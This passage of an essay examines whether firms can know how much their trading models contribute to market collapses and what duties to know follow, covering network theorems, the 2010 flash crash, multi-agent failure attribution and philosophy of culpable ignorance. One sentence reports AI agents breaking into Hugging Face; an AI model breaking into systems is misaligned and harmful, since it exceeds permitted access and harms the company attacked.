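Suppose two firms each own 95 per cent of the other, outside investors own the remaining 5 per cent of each, and firm 1 also owns an asset worth 100 million dollars. Firm 1 then has a market value of 51.3 million and firm 2 a market value of 48.7 million. If firm 1 instead owns 94 per cent of firm 2, and outsiders 6 per cent, the values are 46.7 and 53.3 million. A difference of one percentage point in one holding shifts 4.6 million from firm 1 to firm 2. If firm 1 fails once its value drops below 50 million, a regulator who believes the holding is 95 per cent when it is 94 will judge a failing firm to be sound.

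Hemenway and Khanna prove that the largest possible change is roughly proportional to ε/r, where ε is the change in the holding and r is the smallest fraction of any firm that outsiders own. The effect occurs only when r is small and firms own each other in a circle, because value then passes round it many times. If outsiders owned half of each firm in the example, the same error of one percentage point would move less than half a million.

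These results concern the accuracy that a calculation requires. In the share-ownership model, a regulator with exact figures for every holding would get exact market values, and better reporting would bring her closer to that. But with the two banks that have a recovery rate of 49 per cent, a regulator could know every contract between them and still not know what will happen, because the contracts are consistent with both banks paying and with both defaulting. Joseph Stiglitz, a co-author of the 2016 paper, notes in his slides of the same title that a general network of this kind may have several solutions, or none.

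### Exact data and too little computing power

Hemenway and Khanna also consider a regulator who knows every holding in the network exactly. All the firms are solvent, and the regulator believes that the underlying assets cannot lose more than an amount d in total. She wants to know the largest number of firms that such a loss could bring down. She does not know which assets will fall, so she has to search for the worst combination of losses.

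They prove that this problem is NP-hard. Nobody has found a method for solving such problems whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof shows that a fast method for always finding the worst case would also solve a well-known puzzle about networks with two kinds of members, say investors and companies. The puzzle is to find the largest equal-sized groups of investors and companies in which every investor owns shares in every company. If a further conjecture about this puzzle is true, even a rough estimate of the worst case would take too long to compute for some large networks. The difficulty comes from the sudden extra loss that a firm suffers when its value falls below a critical level, not from circles of ownership.

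The theorem covers the class of possible networks as a whole. Some large networks are intractable, but a particular banking system may be easy to analyse, especially if it has few members or a simple structure. Other ways of modelling a network lead to easier problems. Hemenway and Khanna mention earlier work by Eisenberg and Noe, who gave a simple method for calculating what each bank can pay when banks have only fixed debts and cash, and showed that the solution is unique under basic restrictions. Calafiore and colleagues (2025) show how to compute the worst-case loss in their own model for a range of price shocks, up to the size at which some banks can no longer pay creditors outside the network.

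The committee also wants to know how much its model changes the probability of a collapse, which is a different question from that of Hemenway and Khanna's regulator, who wants to find the worst possible outcome even if it is extremely unlikely. The committee can estimate the change by drawing possible shocks at random, calculating what happens after each, and counting the collapses with and without the model. It may never draw the worst combination of shocks, but a combination too rare to turn up in millions of draws hardly affects the probability. Hemenway and Khanna's theorem therefore does not make the committee's question unanswerable, and the regulator's question could also be answered with unlimited computing power.

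### Two sudden market moves

After a real disturbance, investigators have records of what each participant did, and they need to explain only one day. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. According to a joint report published that September by the two federal regulators of these markets, the CFTC and the SEC, traders were already nervous when a large fund started to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the main share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The fund used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the preceding minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

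The regulators could compare the sale with a similar-sized one that the same fund had made earlier in the year. The earlier sale used a different method and took more than five hours instead of about 20 minutes. The comparison supports the view that the speed of the sale mattered, although conditions on the two days were not the same. The exchange on which the contracts traded objected that the fund's orders made up only 1.3 per cent of the volume on the day of the faster sale. Both the regulators and the exchange could be right, since a small share of the trading can be decisive when buyers are scarce.

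Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every transaction in these futures contracts on 6 May and the three preceding days. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This finding counts against the idea that these traders started the crash by suddenly changing how they traded. It does not show how deep the crash would have been without them, because trading that is harmless on a calm day can do harm when the market is nervous.

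Five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them, a form of manipulation called spoofing. According to the authorities, his orders at times made up at least a fifth of all visible sell orders that day, and so contributed to the imbalance that preceded the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish how much his orders had affected prices. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin used more finely timed data than the regulators had used. They considered it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash, and found the data consistent with the regulators' original explanation.

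Investigators established much of what the fund, the high-frequency traders and Sarao did, and in what order. They disagreed about how much difference Sarao made, because that depends on how other traders would have behaved if they had not seen his orders. More precisely timed records narrowed the dispute, but they could not show which trades those traders would otherwise have made.

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rose again within about twelve minutes, without any news of matching importance. The official inquiry that Svetlova cites found no clear, single cause, but there may not have been one. If many traders each contributed a little, that finding is correct and may be complete. Investigators of both events struggled to isolate the part that single firms played, but this does not show that it is impossible in every case.

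### Failures in groups of AI agents

Contributions are easier to measure, in several respects, in groups of AI agents built from language models. The agents divide a job among themselves and communicate in text, which the system can log in full, and it is clear when a task has failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could read such a log and identify the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive error. The researchers collected failure logs from 127 systems and had people label them, which took considerable effort because the errors are often subtle.

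They compared three methods:

- The model reads the task and the whole log at once, then names the agent and the step.
- It reads the log one step at a time and decides at each step whether a mistake has just occurred.
- It decides whether the mistake is in the first or the second half of the log, then divides that half again, and so on until one step is left.

Even with a complete record of a short event, the best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the responsible agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the exact step. For the step, some methods did worse than random guessing.

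Zhu, Hong and colleagues soon improved on this in *RAFFLES* (2025), where one model proposed which agent and step had caused the failure, while others checked its reasoning and sent it back to try again. On the automatically generated systems in the same collection, this method identified both the right agent and the right step in more than 43 per cent of cases, compared with an earlier best of 16.6 per cent. On hand-designed systems, which tend to produce longer logs, the figure was a little over 20 per cent, up from 8.8. Accuracy more than doubled within months on the same logs, so much of the earlier failure must have come from the method rather than from anything missing in the logs. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) continued work on such failures, using records of the agents' reasoning.

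These methods look for something narrower than a contribution to risk. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This resembles measuring contribution by removal, except that a correct action replaces the step. It has the same weakness when a failure has more causes than it needed. If two agents each made a mistake that was enough to ruin the task, correcting only one would not save it, so neither mistake counts as decisive. The method also works only if something went wrong at a particular step, but in the market, every program may work as intended on the day of a crash.

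Counting participants also does not measure their contributions. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on a July incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators established from the records that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, but this count does not measure how much difference any one of the 700 made.

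### Running the market again without one program

The most direct way to measure the effect of a trading model would be to observe many years with it and many without it. Suppose the yearly probability of a collapse is 3 per cent with the model and 2 per cent without. To detect this difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real effect), an observer would need about

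(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.03 · 0.97 + 0.02 · 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

years with the model, and as many without it. The market would also have to stay the same throughout. Nobody will ever have such data, however carefully people keep records from now on.

A simulation can generate 3,800 years of artificial data in an afternoon. In *A dynamic approach merging network theory and credit risk techniques*, Petrone and Latora (2018) simulated the network of Europe's systemically important banks. In their model, a bank in trouble raises the probability that its creditors will default. They ran the simulation many times with random shocks and calculated each bank's contribution. Contagion became strong for some values of the banks' capital and asset volatility, so anyone who uses such a result needs to know which values are realistic.

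Simulations can also show patterns that an average would hide. In *Systemic Risk in a Multilayer Financial Network*, Xi, Dou and Dang (2026) modelled banks and firms that lend to each other, and found that most runs ended in either a few bankruptcies or the collapse of the whole system. When the average number of bankruptcies rose sharply, the main reason was that collapses had become more frequent, not that every run had become slightly worse. A committee that wants to know about collapses would therefore learn more from counting them than from averaging the losses.

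Counting collapses in a simulation gives a precise answer about the simulated market. That answer applies to the real market only if the simulated traders respond as real ones would, and more runs cannot correct a wrong assumption about their behaviour. Investigators therefore prefer to start from records of what actually happened. An audit trail records every order, cancellation and trade, with its exact time and the account behind it. Where firms must also label each order with the number of the algorithm that generated it, as in Germany, an investigator can identify everything that one program did.

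She cannot simply delete those orders and rematch the others, because many of the remaining orders were reactions to the deleted ones. If the program's sales lowered the price and a pension fund then bought at the low price, the fund's purchase would still be in the log, even though it would never have happened without the sales.

Software allows a better method, because a trading program given the same data and random numbers will place the same orders again. If every firm had to keep a copy of each program it used, a regulator could load them all into an artificial exchange, rerun the day, and check that the prices match the real ones. She could then rerun it without one program and let the others react to the new prices. An engineer can likewise restart a group of AI agents from any saved point with one message changed. Because language models usually choose their words partly at random,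 she can repeat this a hundred times to see how often the task then succeeds.

People are harder to rerun than programs, and they make some of the most important decisions on a bad day, such as whether to switch off a program or buy at a low price. Suppose the firm's model bought shares during a fall, and the price stopped falling when it was down 4 per cent. An analyst builds two versions of the market. Human bargain-hunters step in after a fall of 5 per cent in one version and 10 per cent in the other. Both versions reproduce the real day exactly, because the price never reached either level. When the analyst removes the firm's model, the price falls by 5 per cent in one version and by 10 in the other. She cannot tell from that day's data which version is right.

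Data from other days might help. If the price has ever fallen by 7 per cent, she can check whether bargain-hunters had stepped in by then, though those buyers may have been different people with more cash. Regulators could also have the firm switch its model off on randomly chosen days, then compare price swings on those days with swings on other days. A year has about 250 trading days, so an effect on ordinary volatility might show up fairly soon. The experiment would reveal less about collapses, which could develop differently from ordinary price swings, and other traders might change their behaviour if they knew the schedule.

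### What perfect records would leave open

Suppose a regulator had exact data on every contract, order and holding up to this morning, a working copy of every trading program, and unlimited computing power. Several obstacles would disappear. She would not need to infer anything from share prices, so the errors that Danielsson and colleagues measured would not matter. Her data on the network would contain no small errors for the calculation to magnify, and she could complete Hemenway and Khanna's search for the worst case instantly. These obstacles are practical, though some may always require more data or computing power than a regulator can get.

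Contracts that allow several outcomes would still be a problem. Even with complete knowledge of the two banks' contracts, the regulator could not tell whether both would pay or both would default. The outcome may depend on whether each bank's managers expect the other to pay, or on which payment falls due first. If so, her records were less complete than they seemed, because they lacked information about expectations or timing. If only chance decides, each outcome may still have a probability, which is all the committee asked for.

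The records would also contain nothing about how people would act in situations that have not yet arisen. This is the most serious remaining obstacle, because removing the model creates such a situation, and rarer kinds of collapse have fewer comparable cases. Even a trader may not know at what price she would start to buy. But regulators know how much cash funds hold, which rules oblige them to sell, and how traders acted in earlier crises, and each of these facts rules out some of the versions of the market that would otherwise fit the records.

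Next year's programs and contracts do not exist yet, so no record can include them. This limits any forecast, but the committee can restrict its question to today's market, or ask for a range that covers the changes it considers likely.

These findings do not prove that nobody could know what the model contributes. The theorems establish how precise the data must be and how long certain calculations can take, and the investigations of 2010 and 2014 show what people could not settle with the records and methods they had. There is good reason to think that anyone working inside a single market that cannot be rerun will always have some uncertainty about people's reactions. The committee can accept that uncertainty as long as every version of the market that fits the evidence leads to the same decision about the model. Otherwise, before deciding, it would have to look for evidence that could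 rule out some of those versions.

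## When there is a duty to know and when ignorance excuses

The third premise of the argument is that nobody can have an obligation to know what nobody can know. After a crash, the firm with the volatility model could use this premise to argue that it had no duty to know how much the model added to the risk, since no one could have known. That would not show that the firm did nothing wrong, because it may have neglected another duty, such as a duty to inquire, to keep records, or not to run a model whose effects nobody can know.

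### What someone has to be aware of to deserve blame

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an action only if she had enough control over it and was sufficiently aware of what she was doing. This awareness requirement is called the epistemic condition. The main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) is John, who presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him, unless he is to blame for the mistake. To deserve blame directly, he may have to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences, and some alternative.

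Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee the consequences of an act to be blamed for them. Some require a belief that a specific harm might occur, such as Mary breaking her arm, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt. The looser view is more plausible. A drunk driver is still to blame even if he had no idea which pedestrian he would hit, and a fund manager can foresee that selling heavily alongside many others could hurt people. On the stricter view, hardly anyone is ever to blame for a market collapse, since nobody foresees the exact afternoon or victims.

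Blame does not require knowledge in the strict sense either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the case of Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic. He bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, so his belief that it was arsenic was true but poorly supported, and most philosophers would not call it knowledge. He is just as guilty as if he had known. Similarly, suppose a fund manager believes on thin evidence that her model makes a collapse more likely. If she is right and keeps running it for her bonus, she cannot defend herself by saying that nobody could have known. People can believe or suspect what they cannot know, and a suspicion may be enough to make them responsible.

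### Culpable and excusable ignorance

Ignorance normally excuses a person who is not to blame for being ignorant. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999), a set of notes for a paper, describes Ed, who walks through a wood without realising that it is private. Ed watched for signs but somehow missed them. He could have checked the property records beforehand, but nobody expects walkers to do that. Rosen concludes that Ed's ignorance excuses him, because the test is whether he did what people in his position ought to do, even if he could have done more.

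An investment firm has to do more than a walker to find out what harm it might cause, since it can harm far more people. *How Much Should a Person Know?* (Hartford, 2019) cites Alexander Guerrero's view that we owe more effort to finding out when more is morally at stake. Hartford's own example is Bob, whose factory releases large amounts of waste near a community. If he never investigates the waste and it makes people ill, his ignorance doesn't excuse him. In another version, he does investigate, and nearly all the experts agree that the waste is toxic. Bob fixes on a few inconsistent findings and persuades himself that it is harmless, because that is cheaper. He still deserves blame, even though he inquired. A risk committee would behave like Bob if it commissioned a study, learned that its model might add anything from zero to five percentage points to the yearly risk of a collapse, and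 wrote "no demonstrated effect" in the minutes.

What people can easily find out also changes over time. Potato farms around Bethal in apartheid South Africa used prison labour in sometimes fatal conditions. A widely publicised boycott in 1959 drew attention to these conditions, so Hartford would judge someone who bought the potatoes unwittingly in 1960 more severely than someone who did so in 1958. Similarly, a firm that has never considered herding has a much weaker excuse now than it might have had thirty years ago, because international regulators have since published warnings about it.

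Rosen later developed an argument that casts doubt on nearly all blame for ignorance. *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (FitzPatrick, 2008) reconstructs it from a 2004 paper. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance, and she is to blame for that only if she earlier failed in a duty to inform herself. But if she did not realise at the time that she was failing in that duty, the same question arises about this further ignorance. The regress stops only where she acted against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. Rosen adds that we can never be confident that this happened, so we should suspend judgement about blame. On this argument, a fund manager who sincerely thought systemic risk was the central bank's business would be blameless for never asking about it, provided she had come by this opinion innocently.

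FitzPatrick replies that people often know that they are acting against their judgement, as he does when he eats a third helping of ice cream in a week despite his cholesterol. More importantly, he denies that blame for ignorance requires akrasia. He discusses Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who is sure that his business practices are right and dismisses anyone who disagrees. Potter would never predict interest rates by relying on a single analyst with a stake in the answer, so he knows what careful inquiry is. But he does not bother with it when the question is whether he is treating people badly. In FitzPatrick's view, ignorance is culpable if we could reasonably have expected the person, given her abilities and opportunities, to take steps that would have corrected it, and she failed to do so through akrasia or vices such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity.

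This account fits many cases in finance better than Rosen's does. A manager who assigns ten people to check a profit forecast but nobody to check whether the strategy could hurt outsiders is in much the same position as Potter. FitzPatrick also allows for innocent mistakes, such as those about facts so hard to discern that careful people disagree about them. He admits that he has no general rule for separating these mistakes from culpable ones.

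His condition supports the third premise, because no steps would have corrected ignorance of something unknowable. But someone can be at fault for not inquiring even if the inquiry would have failed. A surgeon who operates without reading the patient's file has neglected her duty even if the file does not mention the allergy that kills him. She is to blame for not reading it, though perhaps not for the death. Similarly, a firm that never asked how its model would affect the market did not know that the question was unanswerable, and it might have learned something else by asking, such as how many other clients used the same model.

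Hartford doubts that anyone can say in general how much people ought to find out. Any one morally relevant fact is now easy to look up, so it seems reasonable to blame a person who did not bother. But there are so many such facts that a duty to look up all of them would take over a person's life, and Pongiglione (2021) also considers such a duty too demanding. Hartford finds no limit that avoids both this problem and the opposite one of excusing too much. The usual suggestion is to concentrate on the questions with the highest stakes, but she points out that people often do not know the stakes until they have looked.

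It is easier to show that a risk committee has a duty to know than to show this for the shoppers and citizens Hartford mainly discusses. Its members have a defined job, and Hartford accepts that professional roles create special duties, such as a doctor's duty to keep up with medical journals. The members also know that models that react to the same signal can cause a crash. It is much easier to excuse them for overlooking a danger that nobody in finance has thought of.

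### From "ought implies can" to the third premise

The case for the third premise rests on the principle that "ought implies can": if someone ought to do something, it must be possible for her to do it. Write K for "she knows how much the model contributes", O(K) for "she ought to know it", and ◇K for "she can know it". The argument is then:

O(K) → ◇K

¬◇K

therefore ¬O(K).

The second line is the premise about the unknowable contribution. The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion covers only knowledge that is impossible to get. Hartford considers someone who cannot keep up with all the morally relevant information, and replies that he would still have to make some effort. The same holds for a single question that can be answered only in part. If two weeks of work would show that the model adds at most one percentage point to the risk, rather than as many as five, the committee may have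 a duty to do that work even though nobody will ever find the exact figure.

In *Doing One's Reasonable Best*, Montminy (2016) argues that people are to blame for wrongdoing exactly when it results from their failure to do what they can to act morally. On this view, nobody is to blame for failing to find what cannot be found, but someone who could have found out more and did not try is not automatically excused. The duty to know becomes a duty to try to find out, limited by the person's abilities. A regulator who can demand every firm's data therefore has to do more to find out than a firm that sees only its own.

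The principle that "ought implies can" is open to question. A man who gambles away borrowed money can no longer repay it, but many people would say that he still ought to. If they are right, the principle has exceptions when the inability is someone's own fault. A defender of the principle can reply that the man had a duty not to gamble the money away, which he was able to fulfil, and that his creditor still has a claim against him because he broke that duty. He is responsible on both views, so people who have made themselves unable to know cannot use the third premise as an excuse.

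### Making knowledge impossible

The philosopher Holly Smith introduced the term "benighting act" for an act or omission by which someone causes her own later ignorance. John commits one if he throws away the gym's instruction booklet unread. His responsibility for what he does later is then derivative, meaning that it comes from his responsibility for the earlier act. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) explains derivative responsibility with Rosen's example of a man who wrecks his hotel room while high on a drug. Even if he could not control himself by then, he can be to blame for the damage if he is to blame for taking the drug.

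After a crash, the firm that overwrites its trading model every night has no duty to give an answer that only the lost version could have provided. But it could have foreseen that someone might need a copy, so it is responsible for not knowing, just as John is if he threw away the booklet.

It is harder to judge a firm that destroyed nothing and could never have known. Nobody made the model's contribution unknowable by deleting a file, but the firm did choose to run the model. This leads to the strongest objection to the argument. A driver in thick fog has no duty to see the road a hundred metres ahead, because she can't. It does not follow that she may drive at her usual speed. She has a different duty, which is not to drive fast unless she can see, and she can fulfil that one by slowing down. The corresponding duty for the firm would be:

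O(run the model → know how much it contributes).

Even if the contribution is unknowable, the firm can fulfil this duty by leaving the model switched off. If the firm has this duty and cannot know the contribution, it ought not to run the model. The third premise would then be true but would not excuse the firm.

In this strict form, however, the duty is too demanding. The human traders who would replace the model also affect the risk of a collapse, and nobody knows by how much. Switching the model off has unknown effects too, especially if other firms do the same at once. A rule against acting without full knowledge of the consequences would forbid every option, including doing nothing.

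A more reasonable rule would let the driver continue before the fog clears, provided she drives slowly enough to stop within the distance she can see. Similarly, a firm that cannot measure its model's contribution can limit the damage the model could do, for instance by capping the size of its orders or spreading its sales over several hours. The worse the harm the firm has reason to suspect, the tighter these limits should be. To choose them, the firm still needs some idea of which way of trading is safer.

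### Whether anyone is at fault for a systemic crash

Many people usually contribute to a systemic crash, and often none contributes enough to seem a natural target for blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Dennis Thompson wrote about it in 1980 in connection with public officials. According to Svetlova, Mark Coeckelbergh adds a problem of many things, because programs now act on one another between a person's decision and its result. A designer may know what she told her program to maximise but not which of its later trades came from her choices, or how other programs responded to those trades. The problem of many things makes it harder to trace harm back to people, but it adds no new candidates for blame, because it makes no sense to resent a trading program.

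According to Svetlova, Boudewijn de Bruin argued that the customers, banks, credit rating agencies and regulators involved in the 2008 financial crisis all lacked the competence to examine complex financial products properly. De Bruin's remedy is a set of epistemic virtues, including love of knowledge, the courage to revise one's beliefs, fairness to opposing views and the humility to look for them. These virtues would have helped, because the crisis arose partly from products that buyers could have examined but did not. It is hard to say how much smaller the crisis would have been. A bank whose staff had these virtues would have understood its own mortgage securities better, but might still not have known how many other banks would have to sell the same securities in the same week.

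Moggia holds that agents are responsible for how they seek knowledge, whether or not they obtain it. This fits the third premise well, because a firm can inquire carefully into a question that turns out to be unanswerable. It also makes the duty to know easier to check, since an auditor can see what a committee asked, whom it asked and what it did with the replies.

If everyone inquires properly and a crash still occurs, there may be nobody to blame. Aaron James calls this innocence "borne of uncertainty". He reasons that moral principles are meant to guide people's own conduct, so people must be able to follow them with the knowledge and powers they have. Because those powers are limited, he concludes only that "terrible outcomes in which no one is morally at fault" are possible in principle. Whether anyone was at fault for a particular crash depends on what each firm did beforehand, and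 it would be hard to maintain that nobody was careless before the crisis of 2008.

Luciano Floridi agrees that harm can arise from many actions that are each morally neutral, but he does not conclude that nobody is responsible. He writes of "faultless responsibility", which Svetlova places at the opposite end of the debate from the view that nobody is at fault. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because James is talking about blame, and someone can be responsible for helping to put things right without deserving blame. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may owe the neighbour a new one, however well she supervised the child.

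Coeckelbergh thinks that responsibility also includes answerability, which means explaining one's actions to the people they affect. The firm can do this without knowing its contribution, by telling the public what its model does, what it tested, what it could not find out and why it ran the model anyway. Svetlova objects that a direct conversation between AI firms and their potential victims is impossible, because neither side knows who the other is. But the firm can publish its reasons without identifying the Spanish farmer, who can ask his government to require such reports even if he doesn't know which firm to question.

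### Small chances of great harm

A firm that cannot measure its contribution may conclude that the contribution is too small to matter. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore very small chances when they concern very large numbers of people. The standard way to take account of them is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability. Suppose a collapse would cost the public a trillion dollars, and the model raises the yearly probability of one by somewhere between one in a million and one in ten thousand. The expected harm is then between

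10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 1 million dollars

and

10¹² × 10⁻⁴ = 100 million dollars

a year. If the model saves the firm half a million dollars a year compared with a safer one, the expected harm is larger than the benefit at every point in the range, and the firm ought to switch. It does not need the exact figure. If the model saves 20 million, the answer depends on where in the range the true figure lies.

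Some philosophers would reject this calculation because it weighs the firm's savings against losses that fall on other people. They would say that someone else's profit is not enough to justify exposing the farmer to danger. Their view, if anything, strengthens the case against the model.

A more serious objection is that the firm may have no usable range of probabilities. The model sells in some falling markets and may buy in others, so it might reduce the risk of a collapse. If the evidence allows anything from a reduction of one in ten thousand to an increase of the same size, the expected effect lies between a benefit of 100 million dollars and a harm of 100 million. The middle of that range is zero, but using it treats the committee's ignorance as evidence that the benefit and harm balance. Someone can also invent a remote way for almost any action to cause a catastrophe, and another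 for it to prevent one, but expected value gives no guidance if the probabilities are made up.

But the firm can sometimes compare two options without probabilities. Suppose it has several simulated versions of the market, all consistent with the evidence, and in every one of them selling over five hours does less damage than selling over twenty minutes. The firm then has a reason to sell slowly whichever version is right, and if the slower method costs little, it has no good excuse for selling quickly. When the safer method differs between versions, the firm has to rely on duties of another kind.

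### Duties that need no measured contribution

Precaution is the best known of these duties. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Applied to markets, this would mean that a firm or regulator must not wait until the contribution of trading programs to the harm has been measured before limiting how fast they can sell. Precaution has the same weakness as the strict form of the driver's duty, because the measure itself can be dangerous, as when many firms switch off their models at once. The principle therefore supports cheap, reversible measures adopted when markets are calm better than drastic ones adopted in a crisis.

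Firms can also insure the public against the harm. Under American law, if an accident at one nuclear plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, the operators of the other commercial reactors must help pay, even though they had nothing to do with the accident. Firms that trade automatically could similarly pay into a fund that supports people who lose their livelihoods in a crash. The payments could depend on things a regulator can observe, such as how much a firm has borrowed and how quickly its programs sell. If every firm paid the same, careful firms would subsidise reckless ones, and some might take more risks because others would share the cost.

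Courts have occasionally divided liability without knowing who caused what. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had developed tumours after her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy, but she could not find out which of the many companies selling it had made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A market crash is only partly similar, because it may have no single culprit, whereas each woman's pills came from a particular manufacturer, even if nobody could identify it. Market share may also be a poor guide to harm in finance, as the flash crash of 2010 suggests.

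Strict liability makes people pay for harm they caused without being at fault, such as damage from blasting with explosives. The injured person no longer has to prove negligence but normally still has to prove causation. An unknown contribution is a problem of causation, so strict liability would do little for the victim of a crash. Lawmakers could avoid the problem only by making firms liable simply for taking part in the market, which would amount to compulsory insurance.

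Some duties begin only after harm has occurred. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, reports business ethicist Daryl Koehn's view that we should judge a company more leniently if it could not have foreseen a harm, but that the company then has a duty to respond well. This duty includes fast remedies, open communication, fair compensation and changes that make a repetition less likely. The article also mentions a case in which Air Canada was held liable for negligent misrepresentation after a chatbot gave a passenger wrong information. The case shows that companies cannot count on escaping liability by blaming a program. It does not help with systemic harm, though, because it was clear which chatbot had misled which passenger.

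### When ignorance is convenient

If an unknowable contribution excused firms completely, they would have a reason to keep their contributions unknown. Thomas Aquinas used the term "affected ignorance" for choosing not to know in order to have an excuse for doing wrong. FitzPatrick, who adopts the term, thinks that even Rosen would find such people culpable, since they usually know that they are avoiding something they ought to find out.

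The sociologist Linsey McGoey has studied such behaviour in companies and public bodies under the name of strategic ignorance. In her account, people create, preserve or exploit unknowns to avoid liability. This widens the problem to include people who exploit a gap in knowledge they did not create. For example, a firm's lawyers may use the difficulty of explaining crashes to defend the firm in court, even if they did nothing to cause that difficulty.

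Whole systems can have the same effect without anyone planning it. Ulrich Beck, another sociologist, called this organised irresponsibility. One of his examples is a German glass factory whose smoke visibly covered the nearby town in dust containing lead and arsenic. The case ended with a modest fine, and it counted in the factory's favour that three other glass factories in the area emitted the same pollutants. When courts require proof of each polluter's contribution, the more polluters there are, the harder it is to convict any of them. A financial regulator who acted only against firms with a proven contribution to systemic risk would protect traders in the same way, and herding would be the hardest danger to prosecute.

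To separate a real impossibility from ignorance that someone has arranged or profits from, one can ask:

- Would the answer still be out of reach if the firm had kept the records it could have kept and asked the questions it could have asked?
- Would an independent investigator with full access to the firm's programs and data also fail to find it?
- Can the firm answer similar questions when the answers make it money?
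- Would the firm still call the question unanswerable if it had to pay as though its contribution were the largest that the evidence allows?

If a firm overwrites its model, its plea of ignorance fails at the start, because investigators could have learned a good deal from a stored copy. If a firm hides behind trade secrecy, the plea fails when an outsider with access finds the answer. Large funds routinely estimate how far their own orders will move prices, because this affects what they pay. A fund that claims to have no idea how its sales affect others when prices fall should explain why the same method can't estimate that at all. It may have a good explanation, such as that the method relies on data from calm days. The rule about paying tests incentives, since a firm that finds useful records as soon as its ignorance costs it money was probably not trying very hard before.

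Ignorance about how human traders would have reacted to a crash without the model may pass all these tests, since nobody arranged it and no amount of access would remove it. The firm may still profit from this ignorance, because it keeps its earnings while the public bears a risk that nobody can attribute to the firm. This is a good reason to make the firm contribute to the insurance, but not to accuse it of dishonesty. A firm can also fail the test when the model's contribution to a crash is unknowable. If it destroyed its records, it deserves blame for doing so even if they would not have provided the answer, and it resembles the surgeon who did not read the file.

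### A designer, a fund manager and a regulator

The designer of the vendor's volatility model knows how it responds to a fall in prices, and she can ask her employer how many clients use it. She can then run that many copies together in a simulated market and see whether they all sell at once. She has no excuse for omitting this test, because people in her profession have read about the danger of herding for years. She can also reduce the danger without measuring anything, by giving different clients different selling thresholds. We cannot reasonably expect her to know what rival vendors' programs will do, or when human buyers will step in. If her employer refuses to tell her the number of clients, her ignorance of it excuses her, though she should tell somebody that she needs it.

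The fund manager has more to justify than the designer because she decides whether to run the model and her firm profits from it. She should ask the vendor about other clients, find out how common the selling signal is, and keep a copy of every version that trades. If she does all this and still does not know whether the model adds to the risk, she may run it. But she should slow its sales and limit its orders if the evidence suggests that this is safer, and her firm should pay its share into any fund for the victims. Rosen compares people who do harm blamelessly with a careful driver who injures a pedestrian. The driver may feel miserable, but Rosen thinks the pedestrian has no right to resent him. If the market collapses despite the manager's care, the farmer is in the pedestrian's position. He may have no grounds to resent her, but he can still ask her firm for an explanation and for help.

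The regulator can demand information that neither of them can see, including every firm's thresholds. Because she can find out more, "ought implies can" excuses her less. If she never asks for the thresholds, she cannot plead that firms keep them secret. She has limited staff and thousands of firms to supervise, so she has to start where a mistake would do most harm, and we should not blame her for every question she leaves for later. She may also have her own motive to stay ignorant, because if she finds that two hundred firms will sell at the same moment, she must either act or explain why she did not. She cannot discover how every trader would behave in a crash that has not happened, but she can limit how fast programs sell, or halt trading during a steep fall, without knowing how much each program contributes. If she delays such rules until someone has measured each firm's share, she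 repeats the mistake from the glass factory case.

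## Identifying the areas where knowledge is not possible

The argument concludes that duties to know have limits and that somebody should identify those limits. If some facts about a market are unknowable and nobody has a duty to know the unknowable, then duties to know do have limits. It does not follow that somebody should identify them, because a list of unanswerable questions takes work to compile and could do harm if firms used it as an excuse. The argument also has to show that the list would be worth having, and Svetlova offers four reasons.

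### What such a description is for

Describing what nobody can know would help regulators set reasonable duties. Suppose a regulator orders every fund to report how much its trading model adds to the probability of a market collapse. If no fund can find this out, each will pay a consultant to produce a number, and the regulator will receive meaningless figures. She would learn more by asking each fund at what level of volatility its model sells, which every fund can look up.

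Svetlova also wants to weaken the ideal of full transparency, the belief that people could hold firms to account if they could see inside the algorithms. A regulator could read every line of the volatility model and still not know what happens when two hundred copies sell at once, because the code of one program does not describe the rest of the market. This is a reason to look beyond the code, but it doesn't justify letting firms hide it, because the regulator would need the code of all the models to simulate how they interact.

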